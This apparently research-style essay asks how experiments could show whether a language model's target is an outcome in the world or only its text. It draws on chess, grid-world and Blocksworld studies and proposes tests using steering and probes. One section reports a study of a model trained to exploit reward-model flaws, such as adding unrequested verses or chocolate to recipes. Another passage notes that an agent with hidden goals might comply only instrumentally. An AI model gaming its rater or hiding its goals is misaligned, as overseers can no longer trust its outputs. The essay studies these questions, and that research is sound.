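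Leela uses both lookahead and heuristics, and the heuristics sometimes override the lookahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which one of the network's earlier layers favoured the winning move but its final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed much the same lookahead in these puzzles as in those that Leela solved. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from its bias towards safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

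Leela also has an output that predicts who will win. The researchers applied it to the position after the winning move and to the position after the move Leela chose instead. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, it gave the winning move the better chance. The network evaluates one position at a time, so it did not have these two predictions when it chose. The result still shows that a network can look ahead correctly, and rate the better outcome higher when given the resulting positions, yet choose a different move. A researcher who found only the lookahead would be wrong to conclude that it decided the move.

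### What reinforcement learning rewards

Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, usually after the next-word phase. The model writes its own text y in response to a prompt x and receives a reward R. If the reward depends on what the text brings about, training tries to increase the average reward,

J(θ) = E_{y∼P_θ(·|x)}[R(f_w(y))],

where θ stands for the model's weights. The gradient is

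∇_θ J = E_{y∼P_θ(·|x)}[R(f_w(y)) ∇_θ log P_θ(y|x)].

When a model learns to predict a fixed collection of documents, one term of the gradient is zero. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the documents itself, and a term of the same form is the whole gradient.

The hotel deposit shows what this changes. Suppose a model writes the letter citing the law with probability p = 0.4 and the friendly request otherwise, and receives a reward of 1 if the owner returns the deposit and 0 if not. If z is the log odds of the legal letter, then

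dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(R_legal − R_friendly).

If the owner ignores friendly letters, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × (1 − 0) = 0.24, so training makes the legal letter more likely. If the owner resists when threatened, it is −0.24, so training makes the legal letter less likely. The letters are the same in both cases, and only the owner's reaction differs.

Now suppose the model is learning to predict a document containing a friendly letter. The derivative of that letter's log probability with respect to z is −p, or −0.4. Training makes the friendly letter more likely by the same amount whichever owner received it.

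### Why the pressure may not produce an outcome target

Reinforcement learning on outcomes favours whatever brings the outcome about. A system that forecasts results and chooses between them can succeed in many situations, but a simpler system can sometimes earn the same reward. If every letter in training goes to an owner who ignores friendly requests, a habit of citing the law works as well as a forecast of the owner's reaction. If the owners vary and the prompts describe them, the model could learn which kind of letter works for which description.

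A model that relies on habits needs more of them as situations become more varied. At some point it may be easier to learn how owners react and use that knowledge to choose a letter. This is a reason to expect outcome targets in models trained on many different tasks, but we can't tell from the reward whether a particular model has reached that point.

A model could also learn to aim at the wrong outcome. Taufeeque and colleagues discuss earlier work on goal misgeneralisation, in which a network pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended. A model trained to recover deposits might learn to aim for a polite reply if polite replies had always accompanied recovered deposits in training. Its outcome target would then differ from the outcome that training rewarded.

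Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does not reward an outcome of this kind. People compare a language model's replies, developers train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, and the language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Nobody has to act on a reply for it to be scored, so the language model could do well by learning which features of a text score highly.

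*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examined how such training affects prediction by comparing base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions that had gone through RLHF. The RLHF versions were worse at predicting ordinary documents, even after the researchers trained both versions further on such documents. But when generating their own text, the RLHF versions assigned on average nearly 90 per cent of the probability to a single next token, compared with under 70 per cent for the base models.

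Linear probes like those in *Future Lens* also predicted the next few tokens of a model's own writing more accurately after RLHF. When Li and colleagues collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts, about a quarter of the replies to a prompt shared a passage roughly a sentence long. They call these passages an implicit blueprint. They argue that any system that acts towards a goal has to make its future behaviour predictable, because its early steps are useful only if the later ones reliably follow.

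That may be true of agents, but predictable text is also easier for a probe to predict, whether or not the model has planned it. Li and colleagues attribute the better probe scores to this predictability. Their blueprint is a set of passages that the model tends to include, so even if the model plans towards them, it is planning towards text rather than outcomes in the world.

### A model trained to please its rater

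Anthropic's March 2025 study, which includes the rhyme experiments, also examines the internals of a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models. This model is one of the more plausible cases of a language model with an outcome target, because another system gives the high rating, which is not part of the model's own text.

The model's training documents included a fictional study that described what reward models wrongly favour, such as chocolate in recipes or poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training taught the model to exploit only some of these flaws, but it then began to exploit the others too. For one request for a poem, it added the extra verse about 85 per cent of the time, although nobody had trained it to do so.

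Lindsey and colleagues found a feature active on passages about the fictional study and on all 100 of the short dialogues they tried, whatever the question. When they removed the dialogue format and left only the question, the feature was active on 1 of the 100. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.

These features could encode approval by a rater, in which case the model adds the verse because it expects the verse to raise its rating. They could also encode a list of favoured traits, in which case the model adds the verse because it is on the list. Both explanations fit the model's exploitation of the untrained flaws, because the fictional study had described those flaws too. The model also exploited new flaws when a prompt described them, so it must have learned something more general than a fixed list. But that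 could be a rule to include whatever someone says reward models favour, which is still a rule about what to put in the text.

The chocolate example is partial evidence for a text target. When the user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for reward-model flaws contributed only weakly to this answer, though suppressing them still changed it to "vegetables". Features for ordinary cooking topics promoted chocolate more strongly. Training seems to have created a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes, alongside the more general tendency to please reward models.

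The list of traits is therefore enough to explain the results. An explanation based on approval remains possible, because the features respond to descriptions of reward models and the model may treat every dialogue as one that a reward model will score. However, the experiments did not identify a prediction of the rating or test what the model would do if the rating criteria changed. Suppressing the features should remove the extra verse under either explanation.

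### Language-model agents in a grid

The language models most comparable to the Sokoban networks are those that act in a simple environment. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through a grid towards a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose one step at a time, which the environment then carried out. On grids seven squares wide, 97 per cent of its steps lay on a shortest path, compared with 79 per cent on grids fifteen squares wide. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference.

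When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasteful steps led towards it. They suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys help players progress in games. If so, what the model writes in this setting depends both on what usually happens in texts about games and on what would get it to the goal.

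Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's hidden states. One probe, a small neural network, identified the contents of about 70 per cent of the squares and placed the player and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. On average, 58 per cent of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. The researchers take this to mean that many of the mistakes come from the model's inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

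This interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even a map with random errors would make some mistakes look sensible. The model's steps also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one (about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent), so the model must have used information about the grid that the probe did not recover.

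Another probe predicted the next ten steps. Before the model began its written reasoning, the probe got the first five steps right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because paths through a grid often continue in a straight line. After the model finished reasoning, the probe was more accurate on the next step but less accurate on runs of five or more.

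Activation patching gave little support to the idea that the model uses the decoded map or plan. The researchers replaced hidden states with those from a grid where the player or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's steps only when they patched every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the step. Patching every layer at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes had found the map and the plan did not change its steps. In Sokoban, similar changes made the network carry out a different plan, so the causal evidence there is much stronger.

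Some language models write out their forecasts, which makes the forecasts easier to find. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that a model trained to predict how environments respond began to use such predictions when it acted as an agent. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to unknown recipients. The model predicted that changing only the routing settings would not help because the server checks the recipient first, so it changed the recipient settings instead. Before this training, the model had made the wrong prediction.

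The model appears to choose a command by forecasting what it will do, but the evidence for this comes from the model's written reasoning. Haiku's invented working for the cosine problem shows that such reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. The training also raised the model's accuracy at predicting terminal responses from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent, so better knowledge of terminals could explain the better command even if the written forecast played no part in the choice.

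In 2026, language-model agents can work on long programming tasks without help and change their approach when a step fails, so they can keep working towards a distant result. An agent could do this by predicting the results of its actions, or by following habits that worked on similar tasks in training. As Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with other goals might do what its developers want because that serves those goals, so we can't infer what an agent is aiming at from its success at a long task.

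## What experiment would show that a language model's target lies in the world?

If a system chooses its actions for what they bring about, it should choose differently when the same actions bring about something else. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block water as well as a valve does, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

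A line of verse or a list of moves may be well suited to producing an effect even if the model did not choose it for that purpose. To test whether it did, a researcher has to change the effect the text would have and see whether the model writes something different.

### The criterion of changed consequences

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a mouse that stands between two squares and can go left or right. Because of some ice, it reaches the square it heads for with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

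pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. These two figures swap if the cheese moves so that q = 0.1. They also swap if the ice becomes so slippery that p = 0.25, because heading left is then the better way to end up on the right. A mouse that learns of either change and switches direction meets the criterion.

To find out what the mouse is after, the researcher can also hand out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese, it no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice. If it liked the right-hand square for its own sake, it still has one. A language model's text is like the mouse's position in that it may be either the target or a means to one. The researcher can stop the text from affecting the world and see whether the model still adapts.

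The system also needs information about the change. The mouse can learn from repeated trials, and people can be told. If a heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would operate as before, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. They usually don't count a network trained by reinforcement learning either, because its weights are fixed after training. They do count the network together with its training process, because training would have produced a different network in a different world. A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but if its prompt describes a change in the world, the model can produce different text.

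Psychologists use a similar standard for animals. According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), an animal's behaviour counts as goal-directed if it changes when the action leads to a different result, or when the result's value to the animal changes. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and researchers then make the food unattractive by pairing it with an unpleasant injection. If the rat had moderate training on the lever, it now presses less, but after long training it often keeps pressing out of habit.

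*Predictive representations* (2024) points out a weakness in experiments that change only the value of the food. The rat may have stored a record of where each action usually leads and combine it with the food's new value. Such a rat chooses actions by their results, but it would choose wrongly if the lever began to deliver something else. A good experiment therefore changes both what the action does and what the result is worth.

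### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is trying to achieve a given goal. If U scores the results and π is the system's actual policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, then its maximum entropy goal-directedness is

MEG_U(π) = max_{π′ ∈ Π_U} E_π[Σ_D (log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D))].

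D is a decision with n_D options, and Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it. For every achievable average of U, the set Π_U contains the most random policy that reaches it. The formula takes the score of the policy in this set that best predicts the system and subtracts the score of a random guess.

Suppose there is no ice, and the mouse sees the cheese and goes to it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also assigns the cheese a probability of 80 per cent, for an average log probability of −0.50. A random guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A system that can't affect U scores zero.

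Measured goal-directedness depends heavily on which variables U is about. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative, because almost any consistent behaviour looks goal-directed towards itself. They also prove that if a variable lies between a decision and its result and carries the whole connection between them, the system looks at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the result.

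In an experiment with a fixed world, the text is a variable of this kind, so the evidence that the model targets an outcome can never be stronger than the evidence that it targets a text. If the link between text and outcome varies and the model knows how, the theorem no longer applies to the text alone, because the link affects both what the model writes and the outcome.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goal-directedness from ability. Their measure is

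GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max_{π′ ∈ Π_c} E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀]),

where R is the reward, π₀ acts at random and Π_c contains the policies available to a system with the model's abilities. To take invented numbers, suppose random choices build a tower 14 centimetres high, the model builds one of 17 centimetres, and its abilities would allow 18. Its score is then (17 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.75.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a version of Blocksworld where blocks have different heights and the model can take imprecise measurements. It estimated each model's abilities by testing parts of the task separately. Every model measured each block fewer times when it then had to build something than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably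 take more measurements, but went ahead with a poor choice of blocks.

This experiment varies part of the link between text and outcome, because the block heights are hidden and differ between runs, so the same instruction can produce a taller or shorter tower. But a model predicting a careful player's actions would also measure the blocks. The scores measure how fully a model uses its abilities for the goal in the prompt, not whether its target is a tall tower or a good record of someone building one.

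### A Blocksworld in which red blocks slide

An invented example shows what a more specific experiment could look like. A red, a green and a blue block stand separately on a table, and a machine moves them according to written instructions. Ann, who has only ever worked with ordinary blocks, wants blue on the third level, with two blocks beneath it. She could write either of two plans:

- **Red first:** stack red on green, then stack blue on red.
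- **Green first:** stack green on red, then stack blue on green.

With ordinary blocks, both plans work. Suppose people like Ann choose the green-first plan 30 per cent of the time.

With this machine, however, red blocks always slide to the table. This is in the machine's manual, which Ann hasn't read. Under the red-first plan, red slides off green, so blue ends up on red at only the second level. The green-first plan still works because red stays on the table. The model's prompt contains the manual followed by the opening of Ann's instructions, and the machine will carry out whatever the model writes next.

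Emami and colleagues describe each Blocksworld action by its preconditions, which must hold before the move, and its effects. The sliding changes an effect of stacking but none of the preconditions, so every step in both plans remains legal. If a model has learned only which moves are legal, nothing it has learned would make it switch to the green-first plan.

Suppose a model combines the usual wording with some concern for the result:

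log [P(green first) / P(red first)] = log(0.3 / 0.7) + β[U(green first) − U(red first)].

U is 1 if blue reaches the third level and 0 otherwise, and β measures how strongly the model's choice depends on U. If β = 0, the model writes the green-first plan 30 per cent of the time however the blocks behave. If β = 3, it writes that plan 30 per cent of the time with ordinary blocks, 90 per cent when red slides, and 2 per cent when green slides.

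Comparing the last two conditions gives an estimate of β that does not depend on which plan people usually write. The log odds are 2.15 when red slides and −3.85 when green slides, so the estimate is half the difference, or 3.

We can also apply MacDermott and colleagues' measure to trials in which red slides half the time and green slides the other half:

| Model | Goal-directedness towards particular wording | Goal-directedness towards blue's position |
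|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| β = 3 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

These numbers could mislead if only red ever slid. A model that wrote the green-first plan 90 per cent of the time, regardless of blue's position, would still score 0.37 for that position.

### Changing what the words do

If the model switches plans when the manual changes, familiar wording can't explain its choice. A prediction of what Ann would write can't explain it either, because she doesn't know about the sliding.

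But the model's target may be a plan that is correct on paper, given the manual. We can test this by cutting the text off from its effects, as with the mouse. Suppose a note in the manual, which Ann hasn't seen either, explains that the machine is disconnected. The green-first plan is still correct on paper, but neither plan will move anything. A model whose target is the position of the blue block should return to writing the green-first plan 30 per cent of the time. A clear return to that rate would be hard to explain without an outcome target. If the rate doesn't return to 30 per cent, the model may still have an outcome target and be writing correct plans out of habit.

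Arghal and colleagues report an experiment that comes close to changing the link. Their model fetched a key far more often when it needed one to open a door, as we would expect if it were trying to reach the goal square. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without the key. Its choices seem to depend partly on what the key does and partly on what players usually do with keys. But the prompt showed the door, so a model predicting what a sensible player would do would also have fetched the key mainly when there was a door.

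*Code over Words* (2026) changed the rules of a game and found that models choosing moves directly tended to fall back on what they had learned in earlier training. The researchers therefore trained a model on pairs of examples with identical grids but contradictory rules, teaching it to write the current rules as a program. Pairs like these would work well in the experiment with Ann. But a conventional planner used the program to choose the moves, so the study doesn't show what the language model itself would aim for.

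*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) varies the value of the outcome while keeping the task the same. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations in response to pairs of prompts that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, such as which country's people it would save. Judges who couldn't see these consequences compared the two pieces of work. A model whose target is an outcome should do better work for an outcome it prefers, but, as the title indicates, the models' preferences didn't lead to better work. This is only moderate evidence against an outcome target in these tasks, because a model may not treat a promise that its essay will save lives as true, or it may already be writing as well as it can.

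### Changing what the model represents about the machine

A model that switches plans may still be reacting to a phrase in the manual. A researcher can avoid this problem by leaving the prompt alone and changing the model's internal representation of the link. She collects hidden states from many differently worded manuals, some in which red slides and some in which green slides, and computes the average difference between the two groups. She then adds this difference to the hidden states while the model processes a manual about ordinary blocks.

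Before looking at the plans, she should check that the change affected what the model represents about where red will be, and not what it represents about Ann. If she asks the model where red will be after the machine puts it on green, it should now answer "on the table". If she asks where Ann expects red to be, it should still answer "on green". If the answer about Ann has changed, she may have altered what the model represents about Ann, and a predictor would then change its plan too.

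If the model now writes the green-first plan 90 per cent of the time, its representation of what the machine does has influenced the plan. But the added vector might only be promoting the word "green". The researcher can rule this out with a problem that has red, white and yellow blocks, where yellow has to reach the third level. The model should then start by stacking white on red.

### Changing the target

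Next, the researcher uses the manual in which red slides and changes the model's representation of the goal from blue on the third level to green on the third level. The model could write "stack red on blue, then green on red" or "stack blue on red, then green on blue". Both plans, as written, end with green on top, but only the second works with this machine.

Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when researchers replaced one planned rhyme with another and it wrote a new line to fit. So naming green in the last step wouldn't be enough to show that the model's target lies in the world, because a model planning towards a word would also do that. A model that only plans towards naming green there should mostly follow the usual wording and stack red first. If it stacks blue on red instead, it has chosen new steps based on what they will do.

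### Looking for the plan that the model rejects

A model could pass all these tests by following a rule such as "if a block slides, put it at the bottom", without predicting where the blue block will end up. If the model does compare outcomes, then before it writes the first word it should represent the outcomes of both the plan it goes on to write and the one it doesn't.

The researcher would therefore look in the model for a forecast that the red-first plan leaves blue on the second level, and change that forecast to the third level. A model that compares forecasts would then have the same forecast for both plans and return to the usual 30 per cent, while a model that follows the rule would keep writing the green-first plan. Researchers found no representation of each plan's value in the Sokoban network, so such a comparison may be hard to find in a language model too.

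Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a related test of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent acts in order to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good, provided it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

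The green-first plan also lifts green off the table, which could have been the model's target. To test this, we can add to the manual that an attendant will slip an extra block under blue if it ends up too low, so that blue reaches the third level with either plan. If the model goes back to writing the green-first plan 30 per cent of the time, its target was probably to raise blue. If it stays at 90 per cent, its target may have been to lift green off the table or to write a correct plan.

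Ward and colleagues stress that intention depends on what an agent believes. In their example, a man sets out to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He caused the death he wanted, but didn't intend to cause it that way. For the same reason, the manual need not be true. If the model has learned from a false manual that red slides, and wants blue on the third level, it should still write the green-first plan.

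### Letting an action fail

Suppose the model has written "stack green on red", and the green block breaks as the machine lifts it. A screen that Ann can't see shows that the block broke and that a spare white block is available. Ann's next line would be "stack blue on green", but a model that is trying to raise the blue block should write "stack white on red" and then "stack blue on white".

The experiment has to show the model changing its method, because repeating an action is weak evidence of a target. Everitt and colleagues noticed that some weaker models kept measuring the same block because they were stuck in a loop, which can look like persistence.

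The same study includes two tests of how models deal with setbacks. In one, the model is building a tower of 15 blocks when the tower falls down, and it can then rebuild or give up. Models with higher goal-directedness scores mostly rebuilt more, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. In the other, the environment replaces 20 per cent of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities, measured separately, would allow. These models are from 2025, and newer ones might do better.

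*PlanU* (2025) uses a version of Blocksworld in which each action has a 20 per cent chance of failing and leaving the blocks where they were. It combines a language model with a planning method designed for uncertainty. This combination did better than the alternatives with all three models tested, so its success is partly due to the planning method. In both studies, the prompt also reports what went wrong, so the model could try again just by predicting what a persistent player would do. Hiding the report from Ann removes this explanation.

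### What each kind of model would write

The table gives invented predictions for four models. The first two have text targets. One follows the usual wording of plans, and the other tries to write a plan that is correct on paper. The third predicts Ann, and the fourth tries to get blue onto the third level. The percentages show how often each model writes the green-first plan. Ann has read the manual only in the cases where the table mentions it.

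| Condition | Usual wording | Correct on paper | Predicts Ann | Raises blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocks | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Red slides | 30% | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Green slides | 30% | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| Red slides, and Ann has read the manual | 30% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Red slides, but the machine is disconnected | 30% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Red slides, but an attendant will raise blue if needed | 30% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
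| Ordinary blocks, with "red slides" added to the hidden states | 30% | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Red slides, with the forecast for the red-first plan changed to success | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Red slides, with green as the represented target (how often it stacks blue on red) | 30% | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Red slides, and green breaks | "blue on green" | "white on red" | "blue on green" | "white on red" |

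A model that writes correct plans behaves the same as a model that raises blue, except in the conditions with the disconnected machine and the attendant. The changes to the hidden states don't distinguish the two models, because writing a correct plan may also require a forecast of where the blocks will go. So even very good evidence of an internal forecast would not be enough to show that the model's target lies in the world. The researcher also has to show that the model stops adapting its plan when the plan no longer makes a difference.

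### Controls

Almost any large change to the hidden states can alter a plan, as random changes sometimes did in Sokoban. The researcher should therefore add random vectors of the same size, and vectors for irrelevant facts, such as that yellow blocks slide when there are no yellow blocks present. Only the vector for red should produce the predicted switch.

A probe that predicts "blue will be on the second level" may be computing blue's position from the manual, so its score should be compared with that of a probe given only the input. As further precautions, Arghal and colleagues made their probe predict the model's next ten steps all at once, so that it couldn't use its own earlier predictions, and they tried probes of different sizes. If the probes were solving the grid themselves, we might expect the largest to do consistently better, but it did not.

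The plans should be about equally likely as text. The red-first and green-first plans have the same length and the same words, except that "red" and "green" are swapped. Any remaining preference for one plan cancels out when the researcher compares trials where red slides with trials where green slides. But the word "red" in the manual might itself make "red" more or less likely in the plan. The researcher can measure this effect by giving the model a manual for a different machine in another room. If the model also switches plans after reading that red blocks slide there, the words in the manual are causing the switch.

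The link should also be unfamiliar to the model. Advice such as "put the slippery one at the bottom" may be in the training data. A researcher could choose the rules at random after training, such as a rule that a block slides if it is the second one the machine has moved. The model can't have learned which plans go with such a rule, so it has to work out the consequences.

### Whose target is it?

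If a model passed every test with every control, its choice of words would depend on their effects, but the target might still belong to a character the model is writing.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a language model can infer from a text what its likely author believes and wants, and that this influences what the model writes. We made sure that Ann doesn't know about the sliding, but the model may be writing as someone else, such as an engineer who has read the manual and is correcting Ann's instructions. A model that predicts what that engineer would write would match the last column of the table in every row.

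The researcher can investigate this by changing the writer. Suppose Ben must choose between the same two plans but wants to keep blue low. Let c be the weight the model gives to whatever the writer wants, and m the weight it gives to raising blue regardless of the writer. Compared with a manual in which the blocks are ordinary, one in which red slides should change the log odds of the green-first plan by c + m for Ann and by −c + m for Ben. If the changes are 3 and −2, then c = 2.5 and m = 0.5. Most of the weight the model gives to the result would then depend on what the writer wants, and a small part would not.

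A large c would still be interesting, because the model would be using knowledge that Ann lacks to get her what she wants. This is more than predicting Ann, although the target is hers. A large m would suggest a target that persists when the writer changes, but that target might belong to the assistant character that developers train the model to play. To attribute it to the network itself, a researcher would have to find the same target across many characters, including some who would oppose it.

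Everitt and colleagues' experiments leave the same question open. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, and somewhat better when they encouraged it. The model might have a target whose strength depends on encouragement, or it might be writing as a person who tries less hard when told the answer doesn't matter. Everitt and colleagues also measured only goals they put in the prompt, and they point out that a model may have other goals from its training.

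### Why a negative result may mean little

If the model keeps writing the usual plan when red slides, it may not have understood the manual. The researcher can check by asking the model where the blocks will end up. But a model may answer correctly and still not use the answer, just as the models in Everitt and colleagues' study could measure blocks accurately but often didn't. That would show weak pursuit of the goal in this task, and the model might pursue another goal more strongly. MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn that, under their own measure, a system may seem to have no goal if researchers never measure the variable it is aiming at.

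Changes to the hidden states that have no effect are even harder to interpret. For example, patching the layer where Arghal and colleagues had decoded the grid had no effect. They cite other work in which researchers could read a property with probes at one place but had to make edits in many places to change the model's behaviour.

The result also depends on how the model represents the facts about the machine. On grids eleven squares wide, a small neural network identified about 76 per cent of the squares from the hidden states, while a linear probe identified 39 per cent. If a language model stores the facts about the machine in a similarly complicated way, adding a single averaged vector may not change its representation of them, and the plan would then stay the same even if those facts determined it.

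The timing of the measurement also matters. The decoded map was about 75 per cent accurate before the model reasoned in writing and 60 per cent accurate afterwards, perhaps because the model had shifted to choosing its next step. A researcher who looked for the target only at the end might miss a representation that the model had already used.
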